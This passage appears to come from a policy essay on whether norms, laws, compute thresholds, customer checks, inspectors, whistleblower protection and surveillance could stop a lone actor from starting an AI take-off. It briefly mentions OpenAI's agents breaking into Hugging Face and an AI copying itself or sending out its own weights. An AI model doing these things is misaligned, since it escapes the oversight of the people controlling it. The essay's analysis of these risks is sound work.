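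In March, Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues had found the same thing, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back their papers. British physicists were also willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie declined in early April, saying that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already heard about related work.

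On 22 April, the Paris group published an estimate that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.) Two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army that recent work on uranium might lead to an enormously powerful explosive. By publishing, the three members of the Paris group had ended an arrangement that several other laboratories were prepared to follow. The Americans saw no further point in waiting and published their own results.

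A second attempt began in 1940 and worked much better. American journal editors sent papers about uranium to a committee organised by Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, and authors agreed to delay any that might help to make a weapon. In May 1940 Louis Turner wrote a paper about a way to make a new element that might undergo fission, which turned out to be plutonium, but the paper did not appear until 1946. Fermi's group withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used to build a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite in 1941 and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

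The war had changed physicists' minds about secrecy. Even Joliot-Curie's group stopped publishing its most sensitive work, and in October 1939 it left a description of a possible reactor in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. Breit's committee could also enforce the agreement through the journals, because physicists who wanted credit needed editors to publish their work. The agreement had to last only until governments took over the research and classified it.

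In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. AI companies that agreed to keep a dangerous method secret might also give outsiders a clue, since outsiders could notice which subjects the companies' researchers had stopped writing about.

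### Gene-edited babies

Biologists had a fairly clear norm before He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke it. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018, it emerged that twin girls had been born from embryos in which He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child followed in 2019.

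At least half a dozen American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans, including Stephen Quake, William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus at Stanford, Mark DeWitt at Berkeley and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello. Michael Deem of Rice University, He's former doctoral supervisor, was involved in the project. Several of the others told He they disapproved, and Quake urged him to get ethical approval. None of them made the plan public. Some thought they had talked him out of it or owed him confidentiality, and it was not obvious whom to tell, since no international body was responsible for receiving such warnings. Stanford later cleared its three researchers of misconduct.

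Both persuasion and the alarm therefore failed, although a single scientist could have alerted He's university by telephone months before the births. He also needed a lot of help from embryologists, hospital staff and couples willing to take part, and he got some of it through deception. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

The punishment was severe by scientific standards. He Jiankui lost his university post in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. His two colleagues received shorter sentences. Carlson, writing before the trial, had called the scientific community's concerns "unenforceable", which was largely right, because it took a state to enforce them. Since his release in April 2022, He has returned to research and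 said he wants to edit embryos again.

Going into 2026, nobody else had publicly reported a birth from an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not proceed after Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. The norm has come under more pressure since then. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease, while three professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium. The norm is not the only restraint on companies, because Congress bars US regulators from considering a clinical trial of embryo editing.

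### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper describing how they made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox isn't known to cause serious disease in people, and Lederman's company hoped to use it in a safer vaccine. But horsepox is closely related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The work took about six months and cost roughly $100,000. Critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox in the same way.

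Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, was open about his work. He told a World Health Organization committee about it in November 2016, after the virus had been made. The organisation's rules prohibited making smallpox but did not mention horsepox, so he had followed the letter of the norm. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it after a committee on dangerous research agreed that the methods were already known.

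The university, the DNA supplier and the company that paid for the work could each have prevented or delayed it, but none of them had agreed that it was unacceptable. Journals could deny the authors credit only if every journal refused the paper, because authors can keep submitting until one accepts. Breit's committee had avoided this problem in 1940 because editors sent their papers to one place for a joint decision.

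### Why some norms held

The table compares the cases in which a person or a small group could cause the harm alone.

| Case | Who could see it coming | Help needed | Could anyone undo it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Several groups of physicists | 3 people and a journal | No | Published |
| Fission, 1940 | Editors and a committee | A journal | No | Withheld until after the war |
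| Horsepox, 2016–18 | University, funder, later the WHO | A funder, a DNA supplier and a journal | No | Made and published |
| Edited babies, 2018 | At least 6 foreign scientists and local staff | A clinic and willing parents | No | Born |
| Leahy's GPT-2 copy, 2019 | Anyone who read his essay | Free computing time | Not once released | Held back |
| OpenGPT-2, 2019 | The supplier of computing time | Free computing time | No | Released |
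| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face, before the release | A website to host it | Only the hosting | Released and copied |

Someone outside the project knew about most of these acts in advance, but that was not enough to prevent them. He Jiankui's confidants knew more about his plan than almost anyone knew about the others, and still did nothing effective to stop him. In the two cases where the norm held, the people who knew also had a clear way to respond. Leahy had asked people to argue with him, and Breit's editors could send papers to a committee.

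The number of helpers mattered less than whether any of them thought it was their job to refuse. He Jiankui needed a clinic and Evans needed a DNA supplier for his horsepox work, and both found one. A large project has more people who might object, but each may assume somebody else has already checked. In 1940, a handful of editors with one agreed procedure did better than the many people who could have stopped Evans.

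When harm is irreversible, punishment can only deter future harm. Hugging Face could take down the page for Kilcher's model but could not recall the 1,400 copies already downloaded, and no court could reverse He Jiankui's edits to three children's genes. He Jiankui's prison sentence may well have discouraged other scientists. Kilcher's later career suggests that criticism and a lost reputation are much weaker deterrents.

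Norms look weakest against an outside inventor with a few rented chips, who needs no journal, clinic or laboratory and can work without anyone else seeing. They are more likely to restrain an insider, who usually has colleagues who could notice the work and alert managers, although automation is reducing the number of both. They are least reliable with the head of a laboratory, who can withdraw them.

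### Restraint that leaves no record

A list of famous breaches may make norms look weaker than they are, because breaches make headlines while scientists who decide against a dangerous experiment seldom say so. We know about Leahy's restraint only because he had already promised to release his model, and about Turner's only because his paper eventually came out.

The objection has some force, because there is sometimes evidence of restraint. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No one is known to have broken the moratorium before a meeting at Asilomar replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. But relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same government funders, and the delay was short. He Jiankui also looks like an exception, given that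 many laboratories and fertility clinics could have attempted the same thing and apparently did not.

Norms probably lower the chance that a given person acts, but to stop a rogue programmer, a norm has to hold for everyone able to act. Suppose ten groups can release a dangerous model, and each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so without a norm. At least one release is then almost certain. A norm that cut each group's chance to 10 per cent would prevent four out of five releases on average, but there would still be a 65 per cent chance of at least one. With 50 groups, that chance would be over 99 per cent.

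A norm that eventually fails can still delay the first release. If each group is equally likely to act in any given month, a norm that stops four releases out of five makes the average wait for the first one five times as long, for example about ten months instead of two. The delay could be valuable if somebody used it to prepare a defence, or if a law was on its way, as it was for fission and recombinant DNA.

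The objection is much less reassuring about take-off itself. Nobody has yet started one, but probably because nobody has been able to, so this is not evidence of restraint. The scientists who kept to the norms on fission and embryo editing had a working method within reach and could see what it would do. AI developers have shown restraint only with models that turned out to be fairly harmless, and none has yet had to give up a decisive lead.

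## Measures that do not depend on consent

A professional norm can't stop someone who ignores it. Stopping that person takes a measure that works whether or not they agree, such as a lock, a law or an inspector. Each of these depends on controlling something the person needs or on someone being able to see what they are doing. The outside inventor, the assembler and the insider need different things, so a measure that stops one of them may not affect the others.

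### Carlson's licences and ledger

Carlson would protect the key components of an AGI by having developers license them to one another through a distributed ledger, a database that many computers hold in identical copies so that nobody can secretly alter it. The scheme has five parts:

1. Anyone who wants to use a critical component, such as an algorithm that lets an AI reprogram itself, needs a licence. Permission to run the code is separate from permission to change it.
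2. Developers split the code into encrypted modules, so that no one person holds all of it. Carlson compares this to dividing up nuclear launch codes.
3. A program on the ledger releases a module only if two thirds, or all, of the people who have signed a set of safety principles agree.
4. The ledger keeps an audit trail of who used each component.
5. Offenders lose access to resources. For example, people would pay for server time with a digital token that blocks the purchase if the buyer has broken a safety agreement.

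The locking is feasible, because a secret key can be divided among many people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this in 1979. A two-thirds rule would require 849 of the 1,273 signatories that Carlson counted. This would be a good defence against the unilateralist's curse, because the few people who overrate a release could not go ahead alone. Requiring unanimity, however, would block nearly everything. If each signatory had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a release that was in fact safe, all 1,273 would agree about three times in a million.

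However, encryption protects code only until somebody runs it. The computer then needs a decrypted copy, which its owner may be able to keep. The audit trail would record that the owner had used the component, but not what they did with the copy.

The scheme also can't bind anyone who needs nothing from its members. An outside inventor who works out a locked algorithm independently, as Leibniz did with calculus, needs no licence. A developer who never joins has no obligations to the signatories and can buy server time from any company that doesn't require the token. Patents come closer to solving this problem because they bind even people who later make the same invention independently. But a patent owner normally has to publish the method, then find infringers and sue them. Carlson suggests screening people before they can read critical AI patents, but this would not stop someone who can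 work out the method without reading them.

The assembler mostly uses models and methods that are already public, and no licence can make them private again. Carlson concedes that when the means of making a dangerous AI are already available, "there is no solution".

Locks and logs would be most useful inside a laboratory, where the weights are still secret and the company knows who its staff are. A rule that two people must approve every change might have prevented the alterations to Grok's prompt. A company can adopt such a rule without a blockchain or its competitors' agreement. The full scheme would burden companies much more, since rivals would have to put their most valuable code into a shared system. Carlson accepts that the scheme might slow progress and shut out some people with good reasons for access.

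### Compute thresholds in current law

A government can bind developers who have not signed any agreement. Current laws identify the most dangerous developers mainly by the compute they use, because a large training run is expensive and hard to hide.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under European Commission guidelines, lighter duties apply from about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million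 euros. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers three weeks later. The office has few people to follow them up, since its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of their duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the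 RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

#### What the thresholds leave out

At the price Vergnes paid for computing time, 10^26 FLOP costs about $66 million, so the state laws do not cover an outside inventor. Even a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed about half of the innovations Barnett studied. California's legislators knew of this gap. Their law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies may become catastrophically dangerous and require further legislation. New York exempts academic research at its universities, and the AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research.

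These rules mostly do not cover assemblers either. Both state laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The laws count the compute used to modify a model towards its total, but someone who adds a few dollars' worth of training to another company's very large open-weight model does not meet that definition. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a change that large would cost about $22 million.

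The laws apply to insiders only through their employer. A company's published plan must describe how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders. But in both states, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A laboratory that discovers an employee has copied its best model might therefore have no duty under these laws to report it as an incident.

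The penalties are also small. California lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The bill published by the New York State Senate sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can block a model just because it is dangerous. A US Senate draft would give the federal government that power but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

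A fixed compute threshold covers less over time. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, then in two years developers will need about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth as much compute, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. But lowering the threshold far enough to cover discoveries would be very burdensome, because it would also cover a great many student projects.

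### Customer checks

Companies that rent out chips or sell access to models can check who their customers are, as banks do. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. A cloud company can measure how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without reading the customer's code.

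These checks might affect an outside inventor or an assembler who rents chips, but only if they applied even at very low levels of use. Byrnes's new kind of AI might take only $13,000 of computing time to train, an amount many ordinary start-ups spend. A customer could also avoid the checks by dividing the work between several companies, buying chips, or renting from a country without them.

A cloud company can learn little about a customer's intentions from an identity check, because amoral and mistaken researchers usually have real names and clean records. The check would be more useful once a dangerous AI was running, when investigators could trace it to the person who rented the machine and the company could switch it off. That would help only if the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

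Companies that sell access to models can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers they have vetted, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's hacking skills. This would not hinder an assembler for whom an open-weight model is good enough. Neither kind of check restrains an insider, because the customer being checked is the insider's employer.

Honest customers would lose some privacy and a little time to the checks. If the checks applied to small purchases, they might also push secretive customers towards providers that keep poor records.

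### Reporting on automated research

Research inside AI laboratories could become largely automated without the public knowing. Chan and colleagues think existing laws either don't cover this automation well or don't specify what companies must measure. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The developers don't have to give figures on how much of their research AI does.

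Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Companies would report the degree to which compute, data and hard-to-automate tasks are slowing progress. They would also disclose how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers, which would improve the very uncertain estimates of r. The reports would include AI's share of research contributions and the pace of improvement. On oversight, they would cover how a company decides to give its internal systems more responsibility and what has gone wrong with those systems.

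The need for such reports became clear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). New York may be able to require better reports without a new law, because the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*).

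Reports alone would do little against an insider, who might need too small a share of the laboratory's computing to show up in a company-wide total. Chan and colleagues also suggest having independent auditors work inside some companies, and cite the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. An inspector whom the head of a laboratory did not hire and can't dismiss would be a valuable witness, especially once automation had left few other witnesses. To catch a secret project, though, the inspector would need access to individual computing jobs and the skill to understand them.

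Some of their other proposals would directly restrict what a laboratory can do. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research. They could also require companies to run some automated research on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. An air gap would make it harder for an insider, or the AI itself, to send out a model's weights, but it would also slow ordinary work.

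Rapid AI progress is a problem for any system of periodic reports. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, AI would advance between quarterly reports by as much as it now does in two and a half years. Inspectors could notice a change sooner, but a pause would still depend on someone with the authority to order it quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse this authority by slowing every company except a favoured one. None of these proposals would directly restrain an outside inventor or an assembler, but they would give governments a better idea of how close take-off was, and so of how dangerous those two had become.

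### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also protects some employees who report danger. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must share these reports with directors and officers every quarter, but need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it, which is useful when the accused is the head of the laboratory.

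The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many of the engineers most likely to notice a secret training run. Those engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, but a dangerous project may be legal. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. The protections also don't cover telling a journalist. None of the ten sections of New York's act deals with whistleblowers. In Europe, according to 高, the AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

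Whistleblower protection helps more when more people know about a project. If it doubled each person's chance of exposing a secret project from 5 to 10 per cent, a project known to ten people would stay secret 35 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. A project known to three people would stay secret 73 per cent of the time instead of 86 per cent. Automation will therefore make whistleblower laws less effective, because projects will need fewer people. The drawbacks of these laws are small, mainly the time spent on mistaken reports and some risk that secrets leak, and the drawbacks of extending them to all staff and contractors would be even smaller. The laws do not help with an outside inventor or assembler who works alone, because there are no colleagues to report the project.

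### Limits on research and publication

The international agreement that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025 would go much further than any current law. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23. Governments would also track any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The table compares these thresholds with those in current law, at the price Vergnes paid.

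| Rule or project | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the Transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | $26 |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | $6,600 |
| Byrnes's lowest estimate for training a new kind of AI | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | $66,000 |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10^24 | $660,000 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | $6.6 million |
| California and New York | 10^26 | $66 million |

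Even these limits would miss some of the people who matter here. The Transformer experiments used 250 times less compute than the monitoring threshold. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, too few to be tracked. Fifteen H100s running at typical efficiency would pass 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks.

The proposed agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, such as work on more efficient ways to train AI, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Countries would enforce the ban through their own laws, with international checks on whether they were doing so.

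US law on nuclear secrets is a precedent for binding even an independent discoverer. Since 1946, it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1979, the government used this law to get a court order stopping the *Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The order bound a journalist who had never agreed to keep the secret. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper made the order pointless by publishing a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

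Byrnes thinks limits on the research that worries him could not be enforced. That research looks like other work on small models, needs few chips, and could continue in any country that did not take part. He is probably right about a person who works in secret, because nobody can search every laptop for a new learning algorithm, and officials might not recognise one if they found it.

But his own account suggests that the limits would have some effect. He expects so little work to remain at the end partly because other researchers publish their methods and code. If they stopped, a lone inventor would have to repeat much of their work, and a project of two or three person-years might take twenty. A ban would also deter an amoral person who wanted credit, since credit usually requires publication. Assemblers would have less new material to work with, and an insider who leaked a method would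 risk prison.

A broad ban would hold back a lot of useful work, because the improvements that might lead to superintelligence also make medical and scientific AI cheaper, and some help make AI safe. It would also give governments a lot of power over what people may study and say, and American courts might strike down parts of it. Such a ban has little political support at present. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", while the EU supports a much more modest proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

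### What it would take to stop everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies so destructive and easy to use that one person could devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his hypothetical example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

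Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually discover a "black ball", a technology that makes its devastation extremely likely unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can solve the worst global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls the people who would use a black ball even if it greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". A superintelligence that anyone could train on a gaming card would be a black ball if even a few of these people wanted to misuse it, or if others mistakenly built one they couldn't control.

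Bostrom thinks that slowing dangerous research or changing people's motives would help, but that neither is likely to be enough. Stopping every individual would require extremely effective preventive policing. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers, who can intervene within minutes. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now, and he acknowledges that a government could use it for oppression.

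The system would have to be very accurate. Suppose ten people a year tried to start a take-off and any attempt the police missed would succeed. To keep the yearly chance of a success below 5 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.5 per cent of attempts. If they watched a million programmers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, they would investigate about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Programming is also harder to judge from a recording than bomb-making, because writing a dangerous learning algorithm looks like writing any other code. The software would have to understand AI research about as well as the people it was monitoring.

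#### The case against surveillance

Whoever ran the system would become the most dangerous insider, because they would control very capable AI and know what every possible opponent was doing, which would make a coup much easier. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments have tended to end when a new leader loosened control, often after seeing that freer countries were doing better. A world government with total surveillance would have no freer countries to compare itself with, and it could identify reformers before they reached the top. It might therefore last a very long time, which would be a catastrophe comparable to the one it was meant to prevent.

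The drawbacks of such a system would also be certain, while the danger is speculative. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could be trained with so little compute, and Greenblatt put the probability of the extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of expense, but probably not a permanent system for watching people, which carries its own risk of catastrophe and might still miss the one person it was built to stop. Tracking chips makes more sense, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones and tracking them reveals much less about their owners' lives. But it would not cover the gaming cards that people already own, so it would not stop someone whose method worked on one of those cards.

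### Choosing between the measures

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure would work if governments or companies carried it out competently.

| Measure | Outside inventor | Assembler | Insider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson's licences and split code | None if they rediscover the method | Little, since most parts are public | Strong against one person acting alone | Slower research |
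| Current compute thresholds | None | Almost none | Weak, through the employer | Paperwork for large companies |
| Customer checks | Weak | Weak, better for closed models | None | Some privacy |
| Reports and resident inspectors | None | None | Moderate, and the best check on a laboratory's head | Possible abuse by governments |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Moderate while projects need many people | Very low |
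| Research and publication limits | Some, unless they work in secret | Some, by reducing new material | Some, through punishment | Lost research and free speech |
| Universal surveillance | Uncertain | Uncertain | Strong, except against those who run it | Freedom, and a risk of lasting tyranny |

If take-off is many years away, a lead of a few months is worth little, and the cheap measures are the most attractive. Whistleblower protection and reports on automated research would be useful even if a sudden take-off never came. Governments would also have time to see whether research was moving towards methods that need little compute, and so whether stricter limits were justified.

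If take-off is less than a year or two away and still requires a frontier cluster, insiders at the leading companies are the main concern, because few people elsewhere could get a decisive lead. The best measures would be air-gapped networks, inspectors who could order a pause, and rules that prevent anyone from copying weights or starting a large run alone. There are only a few leading companies, so governments could protect their laboratories heavily without interfering in the lives of millions of programmers.

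A new kind of AI that was cheap to build would reverse these priorities, because controls on laboratories would no longer cover most of the people able to build it. Limits on publication and chip sales would become more valuable, but they would work only if governments imposed them before the method was public. After that, preparing defences would probably do more good than trying to find everyone who had a copy.

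Laws can take a long time to come into effect. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later. The RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it. If growth follows the equation with p above 1, METR's central figure leaves about a year before the asymptote, so a law proposed once the danger was obvious could easily come too late. Governments could pass the stricter powers in advance and not use them until there was a measurable sign of acceleration, such as a sharp fall in the time companies need to produce each new generation of models.
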